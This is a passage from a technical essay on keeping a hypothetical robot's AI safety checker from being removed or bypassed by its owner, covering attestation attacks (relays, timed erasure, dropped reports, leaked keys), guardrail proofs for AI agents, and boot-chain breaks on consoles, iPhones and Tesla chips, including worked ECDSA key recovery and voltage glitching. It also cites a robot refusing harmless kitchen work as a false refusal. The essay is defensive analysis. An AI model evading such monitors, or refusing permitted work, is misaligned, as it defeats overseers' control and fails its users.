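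Repeating the measurement at intervals narrows the gap. PDRIMA does this for long-running programs, but it hashes only the parts of memory that should never change. The constraints for the current room change all the time, so an owner could tamper with them undetected. For Jetsons, NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* suggests verifying measurements with Keylime, an open-source tool. *ESAU* (2026) reports that Keylime requests a report every two seconds by default. In that time, the invented robot's balance computer sends each joint 2,000 commands. More frequent checks also take up processor time, and *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) recommends that safety-critical devices spend as little time as possible on attestation.

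*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) describes malware that knows when the next measurement is due and erases itself beforehand. A robot's owner can do the same by hand, running altered software all weekend, then restoring the original on Monday and restarting the robot before taking it to the warehouse. The attestation report will be accurate, but it covers only the time since the restart.

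### A report from a different robot

Suppose the contractor owns two robots and has modified one of them. The modified robot receives the random number at the warehouse door and forwards it over the internet to the unmodified robot at home. That robot returns a correct signed report, which the modified robot passes to the operator. The contractor can carry out this relay attack, also called a cuckoo attack, without forging anything or breaking into any secure hardware. Le Guevel (2026) demonstrated the same idea on phones, where an app's server accepted a clean phone's report on behalf of a modified one.

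*PRA-TLS* (2026) requires the evidence to come from the machine taking part in the exchange. Giving each robot its own certificate helps if the operator knows which serial number to expect. But the contractor could remove the robot's original main computer, leave it running on a shelf and install a different one in the robot. The original computer would then sign reports with the right serial number.

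*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) mentions timing the reply as another possible defence. This works only if the relay's delay is larger than the normal variation in signing time. If signing takes 200 milliseconds and varies by 10, the verifier won't notice a relay that adds 5. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) describes hardware that answers only through a direct wired connection, so an inspector at the door could plug in a cable. That is harder to fool, though a contractor with a workshop could reroute the wires behind the socket.

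For a robot, the authenticated motor commands described earlier are probably a better defence. If the motors accept commands only from a sender that holds the original keys, the replacement computer can't move the body, even though the computer on the shelf can still sign reports.

### A checker that runs but has no effect

The measurements can all be correct even if the checker sees false camera images or the robot ignores its verdicts.

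The evidence has to cover what the robot did as well as what software it loaded, or it won't show whether the robot ignored the checker's verdicts. *KNOX* (2026), a system for supervising AI models on servers, signs a statement for every decision it makes and every run it stops. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system for AI agents on computing clusters that attests whether their observed actions stay within limits derived from the authorised job. The equivalent on the invented robot would be a signed record of each plan, the checker's verdict and the movement that followed. Unlike a computer's actions, which leave traces in software, a robot's movements have to be measured by sensors, which the owner can tamper with.

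### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for chatbots that comes close to attesting a plan checker. In the paper's scenario, a developer offers an AI agent online and claims that a guardrail, a program that filters the agent's actions and replies, is always on. Users can't see the developer's server, so they can't check this claim.

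With Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a TEE. The TEE records a hash *m* of the guardrail and the program that wraps the agent. The agent loads afterwards and stays private. For each user input *x* and response *r*, the wrapper computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*), and the TEE signs *m* and *d* together. A user can compute *m* from the public source code and *d* from the conversation, then verify the signature offline.

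Jin and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification detected every change. They report 34% added latency on average, although the four slowdowns they list, from 25% to 38%, average 30%. Producing a signature took about 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE needs more memory.

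A robot that makes one plan a second could afford 98 milliseconds per plan. It could not sign every joint command this way.

Jin and colleagues warn that their system should not be advertised as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, so a harmful response can have a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and keep trying until something gets past it. Llama Guard also ran on an outside service. The proof shows that the wrapper called the service, but users have to decide whether to trust the answer. They would face the same decision with a copy of RoboGuard that relies on GPT-4o.

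The proof is weaker still when a robot's owner has to supply it. The chatbot developer rents a machine that stays in Amazon's building, and Jin and colleagues assume that Amazon measures the code honestly and protects the signing key. The robot's owner has physical access to the machine that holds the key, and researchers have already extracted such keys from server TEEs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a second endorsement for machines that an organisation keeps on its own premises, but assumes that attackers can't physically reach those machines. An employer might meet that condition for robots that never leave a locked warehouse, but a private owner can't, because the owner is the attacker the proof has to guard against.

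The incentives also differ. A chatbot developer wants customers to see the proof because it may win their trust. Someone who uses a robot alone at home has nobody to convince unless something he wants depends on passing the check.

### Android phones as a precedent

Phone makers have long had to attest devices that are in their owners' possession. An Android phone can create a key in secure hardware and produce a certificate that describes the key and the phone's boot state. A chain of certificates links this one to a Google root key. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to send the chain to a separate server for checking, because a compromised phone can't be trusted to check itself. Most phones that launched with a version of Android older than 7.0 can attest only in software. The signing key they use is in Android's public source code,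 so anyone can forge a report.

Manufacturers traditionally installed attestation keys in the factory, giving the same key to a large batch of phones so that apps couldn't use it to identify a particular one. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how some of these keys leaked. Manufacturers are supposed to encrypt the keybox, the file that contains the keys and their certificates, so that only one phone can use it, but some apparently put unencrypted test versions into products. Anyone who copies an unencrypted keybox can make a different phone produce reports that look genuine. Buyers of leaked keyboxes include people who have modified their own phones and want their apps to keep working, much like a robot owner who wants to keep the maker's services without the checker.

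Google publishes a list of revoked keys and usually adds a leaked key within several days of finding it. It may wait longer if many legitimate phones share the key, because they would all start to fail attestation. If all 10,000 of the hypothetical robots shared one leaked key, the maker would likewise have to choose between making them all fail attestation and trusting the key for longer.

Estimates of how long leaked keys last depend on when counting starts. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keys often last from days to a couple of weeks once widely visible. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claimed in August that unrevoked keys were in circulation and that the company sees misused keys two months earlier on average. Licel sells a detection service, so its figure is partly advertising. Still, both accounts could be right, because a key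 used quietly should last longer than one on public sale.

Google's remedy is remote key provisioning. The factory records only a public key, and Google later issues short-lived certificates over the network. Google can then revoke one phone's key without affecting the others. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. Phones that use it began to receive certificates under a new Google root in February 2026, and Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that they have used the new root exclusively since 10 April. Older phones with factory keys can't switch, so a service that accepts them must keep trusting the method that leaked. Remote provisioning doesn't by itself stop relay attacks, since those use a genuine phone's key without removing it from the phone.

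The invented robot's maker should copy the newer method, though short-lived certificates require a network connection. A relying party can also stop depending on the shared root by pinning, which means remembering one device's own key and accepting only that key from then on. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, from the developers of a security-focused version of Android, recommends pinning, and the Auditor app described on attestation.app pairs with a phone this way. If the warehouse operator pinned each robot's key at its first inspection, a key leaked from one robot could not be used to impersonate another. The first inspection would have to be reliable, and an individual key would let whoever checks it track the robot.

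Many app developers don't use attestation even when it is available. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) examined 125,421 Android apps collected in April 2025 and found that roughly 90% contained neither of Google's two attestation frameworks, including 89.7% of banking apps. Of the banking apps that did contain one, 75.8% relied only on SafetyNet, the older framework, which Google had shut down in January 2025. They infer that these apps either don't use attestation for anything essential or let users continue when the check fails. They looked only for Google's frameworks, so some of the apps may have other protections. Similarly, a robot maker could ship good attestation hardware and find that no warehouse or insurer ever asks for a report.

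### What an outsider can refuse

| Who refuses | What the owner loses | Why it may not matter to him |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, updates | New features and repairs | He may not want updates, and the robot keeps its other security flaws |
| Maker, online services | A planner or other functions on the maker's servers | He can run a model of his own |
| Site operator | Entry to a warehouse, hospital or public building | He may use the robot only at home |
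| Insurer | Cover for accidents | He may not need insurance or care about it |

Refusing updates is the least attractive of these because it makes the robot less safe and hardly inconveniences an owner who was already avoiding updates. Denying site access is the strongest because a guard can physically stop the robot. The maker could also encrypt the planner's weights and release the key only after the robot passes a check. Birkholz and colleagues describe such a scheme for protecting models, in which the customer is a possible attacker. But once the robot has passed, the key is inside a machine that the owner controls.

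Refusals made online don't affect a robot that never connects. An owner can also stay connected and block only the unfavourable reports, which *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* calls a dropping attack. The maker can't tell this apart from a broken router. A warehouse operator can treat a missing report as a failure and keep the robot out, but a private house has no such operator.

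The maker could make the robot's own motor controllers the relying party, so that they work at full strength only if they have received a favourable result from the maker's server within, say, the past 30 days. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar watchdog, which forces a computer to restart unless the watchdog regularly receives fresh results. Small motor controllers may be too weak for public-key signatures, but *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) presents a protocol that doesn't require them on the receiving device. The controllers would also need a clock that the owner can't turn back, though counting hours of motor use might be good enough.

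This stops an owner from evading the checker by keeping the robot offline, as long as the owner can't replace the controllers' firmware. But a robot on a remote farm also weakens every month it spends without a connection, and all the robots weaken if the maker goes bankrupt. Owners of the abandoned Magic Leap headsets had a similar problem, which prompted a skilled researcher to break the headset's boot chain.

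### Stopping, limited operation or a warning

Suppose the maker checks all 10,000 robots once a day and 0.1% of unmodified robots fail by mistake, which gives about 10 false alarms a day. If five owners have removed their checkers with a per-device attack, about 15 robots fail on the first day, and two thirds of them belong to innocent owners.

Repeating the check an hour later rules out most failures caused by network faults, but not those caused by the maker's own mistakes. If the maker releases an update and forgets to publish the new reference values, every robot that installs the update will fail, however often the check is repeated. Services that check Android phones faced a similar risk in April 2026, because any that had not added Google's new root certificate would have rejected phones that had not been tampered with.

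An immediate stop is therefore a poor response to a single failure. It can also be dangerous in itself. A slow wheeled robot can usually brake and stay where it is, but a legged robot needs its motors to remain upright. If a 35 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases

35 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules,

about as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 2.1 metres. Feng and colleagues note that the right way to stop depends on the robot and its risk assessment, and that a joint lock or brake acting at the wrong moment can make it drop a load. The humanoid should finish its step, put down what it is carrying and sit before its motors switch off. The emergency stop button should work separately from all of this.

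In limited operation, the robot moves slowly, uses little force and refuses jobs near people. The balance computer or the motor controllers have to enforce these limits, because the owner may have replaced the software on the main computer. The maker could match the response to the kind of failure:

| What the verifier sees | Possible innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Network fault or remote site | A warning, then limited operation when the last favourable result expires |
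| Unknown hashes on many robots at once | The maker did not publish its reference values | None on the robots until the maker has checked its own records |
| An unknown rule file on one robot | Damaged storage | Limited operation and an offer to reinstall the software |
| A revoked attestation key | A shared key leaked from another robot | Limited operation until an inspector has issued a new key |

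A full stop makes sense if the robot still fails after a reinstallation or an inspection, and only once it is sitting down.

A warning that the checker is gone won't affect an owner who removed it on purpose, but it can help people who may not know, such as a second-hand buyer or the rest of the household. A light on the robot's chest would alert them, as long as it's wired to a part that the owner can't easily reprogram.

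## How long such protection lasted on consoles and phones

A robot maker who locks the boot chain needs the lock to last about as long as the robot. Nobody has sold locked humanoids for long enough to show whether it will. But makers of game consoles and iPhones have tried for many years to stop owners from running unapproved software, and hackers have published much of what they found.

The table counts the years from each product's release to the first public attack on its boot chain.

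| Device | Release | First public defeat of the boot chain | Kind of flaw | Work on each unit | Could an update fix it? | What newer hardware changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Mid-2002, about half a year | Secret key exposed on a bus | Fitting a small circuit board (a modchip) | No | New hidden boot code, which hackers also broke |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | August 2011, 5.8 years | Fault injection | Soldering in a modchip | Updates made it harder, but hackers adapted | The last circuit board version resisted the attack |
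| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010, 4.1 years | Signing mistake that revealed the private key | Installing software | Only on consoles that installed the update | New early boot code |
| iPhone 4S to iPhone X | October 2011 to November 2017 | September 2019 (checkm8), 1.9 to 8 years | Boot ROM bug | A cable and a computer, at every start | No | The A12 chip corrected the bug |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026, 12.3 years | Fault injection, with two voltage faults | Several hardware modifications | No | Protection against voltage faults |
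| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018, 1.1 years | Boot ROM bug | A cable and a way into recovery mode | No | Corrected boot ROM |
| iPhone XS to iPhone 11 | September 2018 to September 2019 | June 2026 (usbliter8), 6.7 to 7.7 years | USB hardware bug and a bad boot ROM setting | A cheap board, at every start | No | The A14 chip appears to have the right setting |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | None confirmed by October 2026 | Boot keys reportedly leaked | Unknown | Not the keys | No confirmed change |

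These figures are upper limits, because someone may have had an unpublished attack earlier. *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (Belic, 2026) reports that the company behind usbliter8 sells hacking tools to government agencies. The company could have known about the flaw for years before publishing it.

The table also leaves out attacks on software that is already running, which may be all an owner needs to get around a robot's safety checker. By early 2007, little more than a year after the Xbox 360's release, a flaw in its hypervisor let people run unsigned code. Hackers published an attack on the PlayStation 5's kernel in October 2022, less than two years after that console's release. Microsoft and Sony could fix these flaws with updates, but owners who declined the updates kept the flaws. If a robot's checker runs as an ordinary Linux program, these shorter times are the relevant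 ones.

### The original Xbox: a secret on a bus

Microsoft wanted to keep the Xbox from running copied games, unofficial applications and other operating systems, as Steil (2005) explains in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. Microsoft hid a tiny program inside one of the console's chips. That program ran first and used a secret key to decrypt the next program, which was stored in ordinary flash memory. The flash memory also held a decoy start-up program to mislead anyone who examined it.

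Each time the console started, the hidden program travelled unencrypted over a fast bus from another chip to the processor. Microsoft had apparently relied on the speed of the bus to prevent interception, but a researcher built simple hardware to record the traffic and recovered the key within months of the console's release.

Encryption and decryption used the same key, so anyone who had it could prepare a replacement program that the Xbox would accept. All the consoles shared this key, so after one person had done the difficult work, other owners only had to fit a modchip.

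The invented robot's boot chain avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, but the tags on the robot's motor commands depend on symmetric keys like the Xbox's, and those keys should never cross a wire unencrypted. Makers of industrial equipment have repeated Microsoft's mistake of giving every unit the same secret. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes a line of Siemens factory controllers that all hold the same cryptographic material, so someone can use the security chip from one controller to produce altered firmware for another.

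### The PlayStation 3: a signing mistake

Sony did use public-key signatures on the PlayStation 3, but made them in a way that gave away the private key. The signature scheme, ECDSA, requires a new secret random number *k* for every file. From *k*, the signer computes a public number *r*. If *h* is the file's hash, *sk* the private key and *n* a fixed public number, the rest of the signature is

s = (h + r × sk) ÷ k (mod n),

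where "mod n" means that all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *n*.

Anyone can see *h*, *r* and *s*. With one signature, that leaves one equation and two unknowns, *k* and *sk*, so nobody can solve it. Sony used the same *k* every time. Two signed files then give two equations with the same two unknowns, and ordinary algebra yields

k = (h₁ − h₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂) and sk = (s₁ × k − h₁) ÷ r.

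In a toy example, n = 101 and r = 5. One file has the hash 20 and the signature value 4, and another has the hash 33 and the signature value 78. The first formula gives k = 13 ÷ 74, which is 7, because 7 × 74 = 518 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 101. The second gives sk = 8 ÷ 5, which is 42, because 42 × 5 = 210 leaves a remainder of 8. Sony's numbers were far larger, but a computer solves the same equations in a fraction of a second.

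Hackers presented the mistake at a conference in December 2010. Within days, one of Sony's most important private keys was on the internet, and people could sign their own programs so that a PlayStation 3 accepted them as Sony's, without opening the console. According to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, this led to homebrew (software that owners write themselves), piracy and cheating. Sony's next update used new keys, but it didn't protect consoles whose owners refused to install it. Later models had different early boot code.

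Guarding the robot maker's signing key with a hardware security module would not prevent this if the module's random numbers were bad. The usual remedy is to calculate *k* from the private key and the file, so that different files get different values. An assessor can look for the crudest form of the mistake from outside by comparing the maker's signed releases. If two different files signed with the same ECDSA key have the same *r*, the key is no longer secret.

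### The Switch: a boot ROM bug

Nintendo built the Switch on NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip, whose boot ROM has a recovery mode for repairing consoles that won't start. In this mode, the boot ROM accepts messages over USB before it has verified anything. It copied incoming data into a reserved area of memory without checking that it would fit. Data that ran past the end (a buffer overflow) overwrote the information that determines what the processor runs next, so a carefully made message could start unsigned code.

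NVIDIA had tried to keep the boot ROM's code secret. MITRE's *TID-105* describes how researchers disturbed the chip's power supply just as the boot ROM was supposed to turn on its read protection. The protection stayed off, so the researchers were able to copy the code, and they found the buffer overflow by studying it.

The researchers needed laboratory skill to perform the fault injection on their own hardware, but other owners needed only a cable and a file to use the resulting attack. A maker therefore can't dismiss an attack as impractical just because it requires a laboratory, since the laboratory work may produce a reusable attack on every other unit.

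Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, notes that the Switch modding community developed its tools less than two years after launch. Nintendo could correct the boot ROM only in newly manufactured consoles. The Shield television box that Lu repaired through a boot ROM flaw uses the same chip. A robot maker who buys a widely used module faces this kind of risk, because people who have never seen the robot may be searching for flaws in its chip.

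Fixing new units also leaves the old ones on the market. According to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak*, buyers sought out early, unpatchable PlayStation 3 and Switch models second-hand. A robot with a known boot ROM bug might likewise become worth more than the safer model that replaced it.

### The Xbox 360: a fault in the comparison

On the Xbox 360, each program in the startup sequence computed the hash of the next one and compared it with a stored value. In 2011, hackers published the Reset Glitch Hack, which slowed the processor and sent it a reset pulse too short to restart it. The pulse disturbed the comparison, so the processor treated two different hashes as equal and ran a modified program.

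The hash function and the program that made the comparison contained no errors, but the processor failed to carry out their instructions. A code review would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The pulse didn't work every time, but the modchip could restart the console and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts is 1/*p*. At 25%, that would be four attempts, which an owner would hardly notice. A designer can make the attack much slower by ensuring that the attacker needs two independent faults. If each has a 25% chance of success, both succeed in 1 attempt out of 16. If the designer also reduces each probability to 1%, both succeed in 1 attempt out of 10,000.

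### The Xbox One

In a 2019 talk on the Xbox One's protection, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen said that almost every earlier console had some protection against piracy, and that hackers had modified every one of them. Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011 and designed the Xbox One's protection with AMD and Microsoft's hardware team, according to Microsoft's page *Tony Chen*.

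Chen's team treated the owner as an attacker with tools. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a conference report on a version of the talk, compares the job to building a nuclear shelter in hostile territory.

The team therefore decided that the Xbox One should treat anything it read from flash memory, the hard disk or even main memory as untrusted. The original Xbox's secret had leaked as it passed between chips, so the Xbox One had to do all its security-critical work inside one custom chip. A separate security processor on that chip starts first and verifies the rest of the system.

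Microsoft also expected attackers to break individual layers. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that announced the hack, calls the applications, kernel, hypervisor and firmware "disposable". Each had its own signatures and keys, and the keys changed between versions. Someone who broke one version could not use that break to decrypt or run later updates and games.

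On the Xbox One, only the security processor's boot ROM could not be replaced. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, it contained about 19 KB of executable code, small enough for engineers to review closely. It required two signatures, used hardware to restrict what each part of memory could do, and inserted random delays so that an attacker could not easily time a fault. Microsoft had also disabled the debug connections.

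#### The two voltage faults of 2026

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack he had used to break this boot ROM. He briefly dropped the chip's supply voltage twice during one startup. The first drop made the processor skip the loop that turns on memory protection. The second disrupted the copying of data he had placed in flash memory, and the processor jumped into that data and ran it as a program.

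All this happened before the boot ROM had derived any keys or checked any signatures. Gaasedelen could then decrypt the firmware and run unsigned code at every later stage. Microsoft can't fix the flaw in consoles it has already sold.

The difficult part was finding the right moments to inject the two faults. Gaasedelen could not see the running code, so he inferred what it was doing from small changes in power consumption and from when the chip read its flash memory. Semiconductor Engineering reports that each fault worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about 1 in 10,000 runs, and that finding reliable settings took millions of trial runs. If a run takes one second, three million runs take about 35 days. Once the settings are known, 10,000 runs take under three hours.

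Bliss works only on the 2013 model and not on the later Xbox One S and X, according to Pure Xbox. Microsoft had advertised protection against glitches as a feature of the Xbox One X in 2018, in Weston's *Hardening With Hardware*. The 2013 model was therefore the weakest of the Xbox One family, yet its protection lasted twelve years.

#### Strong design or weak motive

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, praises the hardware design but argues that Microsoft's best defence was that nobody cared enough about the console to spend months attacking it.

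In 2016, Microsoft opened an official developer mode on ordinary Xbox Ones, which let owners install their own programs, including emulators of older consoles. Hobbyists who wanted to do this no longer had to break the console's protection. Many Xbox One games also came out for PCs, where they were easier to pirate.

But weak motive doesn't explain why Bliss took so much work. Even a skilled person making a serious attempt had to build his own instruments and run millions of trials. The Switch's boot ROM offered no comparable resistance. Chen's 2019 abstract also lists the PlayStation 4 among the consoles that nobody had cracked for piracy, but according to IBTimes UK, hackers eventually jailbroke it widely through flaws in its kernel. The Xbox One and PlayStation 4 came out in the same month, so age alone doesn't explain the difference, although the PlayStation 4 had no such developer mode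 and probably attracted more effort.

The PlayStation 3 is a mixed precedent for developer modes. Sony let owners install Linux on it until April 2010, and hackers revealed the signing mistake eight months after Sony withdrew the option. This fits the idea that people have less motive to break a device's protection if they can officially run their own software on it. However, a hacker had already used Linux to break into the console's hypervisor in January 2010, and Sony removed Linux after that.

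Microsoft kept the Xbox One's developer mode separate from the retail games it wanted to protect by not letting the console run them in that mode. The equivalent for a robot is the low limit on speed and force suggested earlier.

#### Why Bliss will spread slowly

Each console needs several hardware modifications, and Pure Xbox doubts that an ordinary owner would want to try them. Pirates also have little financial incentive to modify a console that Microsoft has already replaced. If a game costs $60 and the modification costs $600 in parts and labour, an owner has to copy ten games to break even.

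This could change if someone automates the work. TechSpot mentions speculation about a modchip for Bliss, and on the Xbox 360 a cheap modchip eventually reproduced what had started as a delicate experiment. The earlier example of 10,000 robots assumed that five would lose their checkers to a per-device attack and 500 to a reusable one. If repair shops fitted a modchip for $300 and a fifth of the 500 willing owners paid, 100 robots would lose their checkers.

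### iPhones under checkm8 and usbliter8

On 27 September 2019, a hacker called axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a bug in the iPhone's boot ROM. The exploit worked on every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, some of which Apple was still selling. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to phones with the A12 or A13 chip, in which Apple had fixed the bug.

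The usbliter8 attack defeats those chips. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (18 June 2026) traces the attack to a hardware bug in the USB controller, which tracks where in memory to put the next message. If the controller receives messages shorter than the standard allows, it miscounts, and the position gradually moves backwards into memory that belongs to the boot ROM's program.

Apple's chips have a memory filter that should block such writes, but the boot ROM on the A12 and A13 leaves it open, which makes the hardware bug a permanent flaw on those two generations. The A14 and later chips appear to set the filter correctly. On the older A11, the USB software resets the position after every message, so the error never builds up.

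An attacker needs physical access to the phone, and has to put it into recovery mode and connect it to a small microcontroller board. Such boards cost a few dollars. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack itself takes under two seconds. Under the definitions used here, the attack is reusable even though it requires hardware, because the board is standard and the program is free.

The same chips are in watches, tablets and the HomePod mini speaker, and 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* also lists a monitor. TechSpot notes that the iPhone 11 will still receive Apple's next major system update, so the phone's boot security ended before Apple's support did.

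Once an attack is public, other people can finish the parts that its discoverers left out. Less than four weeks after the usbliter8 attack was published, Elcomsoft, which makes software for extracting evidence from phones, released an improved version for the A12 (*A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches*, 2026). The company wanted the attack to work with existing tools.

#### Whether the changes survive a restart

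MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reported that the attack installs code that survives a restart, and TechSpot wrote that altered firmware survives reboots. But the developers' project page, Paradigm Shift's *usbliter8*, describes the attack as "tethered", meaning someone has to repeat it each time the phone starts.

The disagreement seems to come from two meanings of "restart". According to CyberInsider, the attack on the A13 makes a modified copy of the boot ROM's program in temporary memory and starts that copy. The attacker's changes survive this internal restart and last for the current recovery session. They can't survive a loss of power, because that clears temporary memory and the original boot ROM is unchanged. At the next normal start, the phone verifies signatures as before and rejects any altered system files the attacker left in storage.

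This is a nuisance for a phone owner, because a flat battery undoes the jailbreak. Humanoids have plenty of room inside for the board, and a robot's owner could leave it permanently connected so that it repeats the attack at every start.

#### What the Secure Enclave still protected

The Secure Enclave is a separate processor in the iPhone that guards passcodes and the keys to encrypted data. Neither checkm8 nor usbliter8 broke it. Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* relays that checkm8 does not bypass the Enclave or the fingerprint reader. Someone who steals a phone and runs usbliter8 controls how the phone starts but can't simply read the owner's data. Paradigm Shift warns that control of the boot ROM opens new ways to attack the Enclave, so this protection may not last.

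Jailbreaking can leave even the phone's owner less protected. *palera1n*, a jailbreak for phones with the older bug, requires people with an iPhone 8 or iPhone X to switch off their passcode while the phone is jailbroken.

This supports putting a robot's plan monitor on its own processor, with its own boot ROM, so that one bug doesn't defeat both computers. The comparison is limited, though, because the Enclave protects secrets, which it can do by not releasing them, while a plan monitor also depends on the motors.

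### The PlayStation 5 keys

On 31 December 2025, people in the PlayStation hacking community began to discuss what appeared to be keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. Most of the press coverage is based on one blog, The CyberSec Guru. In *PlayStation 5 ROM keys may be out in the wild*, Maruccia repeats the blog's account that one hacker posted information about the keys and another corroborated it. Tom's Hardware called the leak alleged, and Sony had not commented when that article was published.

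What such a leak would allow depends on the kind of key:

| Key | Where it is | What someone can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | In every console | Read the encrypted boot programs and look for flaws |
| Public key for checking signatures | In every console | Check Sony's signatures, but not produce them |
| Private signing key | At Sony | Sign replacement boot programs |

The leaked keys are probably decryption keys. A console does not need the private signing key, so a sensible design leaves it out, and copying the boot ROM would not reveal it. The leak could also include a key used for authentication if the console, like the original Xbox, uses an internal secret key to check whether a program is genuine. Joshi notes in *PS5 ROM Keys Leak* that producing code the console will accept depends on which keys and signing schemes leaked.

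Some reports ignored this distinction. Harper wrote in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* that the console had "essentially been cracked". Tom's Hardware was more careful and said the keys would help people study the boot program but did not amount to a jailbreak. Reports agree that Sony can't replace the keys in consoles it has already sold.

A public jailbreak called Relapse, which worked on many versions of the PlayStation 5's software, followed nine months later. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported it on 30 September. Relapse doesn't work on every version, which suggests that the flaw is in software Sony can update, not in the boot ROM. On 20 October, Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, described a video of an apparent kernel exploit on the newest version.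 Finding a kernel flaw doesn't require the boot keys, though being able to read more of the system's code may help.

The boot chain may therefore still be intact nearly six years after release, even though owners with the right software version can already run what they like. That would defeat a plan checker that depends on the kernel.

### What the record suggests for robots

Within five years of release, hackers had publicly broken the boot chains of the Xbox, PlayStation 3, Switch and iPhone X, but not those of the Xbox 360, Xbox One, PlayStation 5 and the two later iPhone generations. After ten years, only the Xbox One's remained unbroken, though the PlayStation 5 is not that old yet. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they don't give a failure rate. Still, a maker who promises ten years of protection is promising to match the best result in the table.

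A robot will attract fewer attackers than a console that sold tens of millions of units. The cost of developing an attack also weighs more on a small product line. If an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* to carry out on each unit, and *N* owners use it, the cost per owner is

F ÷ N + c.

If an attack costs $200,000 to develop, that comes to 20 cents each for a million console owners, or $400 each for 500 robot owners. This difference helps the robot maker less than it seems, because hobbyists often work for free and an attack on a common chip may already exist for another product.

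Console makers can also punish owners in ways that a robot maker can't. IBTimes UK describes waves of bans from Sony's online services after the PlayStation 4 jailbreaks. In September 2026, Harper's *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice* warned owners who wanted to play the forthcoming *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Players have a reason to stay on good terms with Sony because they want new games and other people to play with, but someone who wants a robot to hurt a neighbour needs neither.

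For the same reason, the Xbox One's disposable layers would be less useful on a robot. They stop someone who has broken version 5 from running games made for version 6. A robot's owner can break version 5, remove the checker and never install version 6, and the robot can still lift and carry as before.

A robot's maker can partly control how much reason owners have to jailbreak it. *A jailbroken PlayStation 5 can play PS2 discs* (Shanklin, October 2026) describes a harmless reason to jailbreak a console. A robot that keeps refusing to chop vegetables because it would have to hold a knife gives ordinary owners an equally harmless reason to look for a jailbreak. Reducing those false refusals might delay the first public attack as much as adding another layer of hardware would.

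## What owners and researchers have unlocked on cars, drones and robots

Some of the software locks on cars, drones and robots exist to prevent injuries, so attacks on these machines are more relevant to a plan checker than attacks on consoles and phones are. Researchers carried out many of the published attacks, and they usually stop once they control the computer. Owners tend to go further, because they want the machine to do something its maker has blocked.

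### Research on Tesla's computers

Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance computers of 2016 and 2017 contain NVIDIA's Tegra X2, the successor to the chip in the Switch. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, describes a fault injection attack on this chip. NVIDIA built in a bootloader for factory tests, which fuses disable in customers' chips. The attack turned it back on by briefly lowering the voltage. The bootloader runs code with the highest privileges without checking for a signature.

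The first two successes came after about eight hours of automated trials. Once the researchers had narrowed down the timing, the attack took less than ten seconds, and usually less than two. They copied the boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next boot stage. They worked on a Jetson TX2 development board, not in a car, and changed no driving function.

The fuses kept the right values throughout the attack. An assessor who reads a robot's fuses therefore learns how the maker configured the chip, but not whether a voltage fault can bypass that configuration.

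NVIDIA reproduced the attack and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For the vulnerable chips, it suggested covering the power lines with tough epoxy or metal shielding. The researchers replied that an attacker targeting a single device could move the chip to a different circuit board. But moving the chip takes skilled work on every unit, so epoxy could still stop most robot owners.

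In December 2025, when the Tegra X2 was almost ten years old, Katze presented a USB attack on it. As researchers had done with the Switch, she used fault injection on a development board to copy the boot ROM, then studied the code and found a flaw in its recovery mode. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, and no update can fix it. Katze's exploit also runs on Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers. Her abstract describes control of the computer but no change to how a car drives.

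#### The seat heaters

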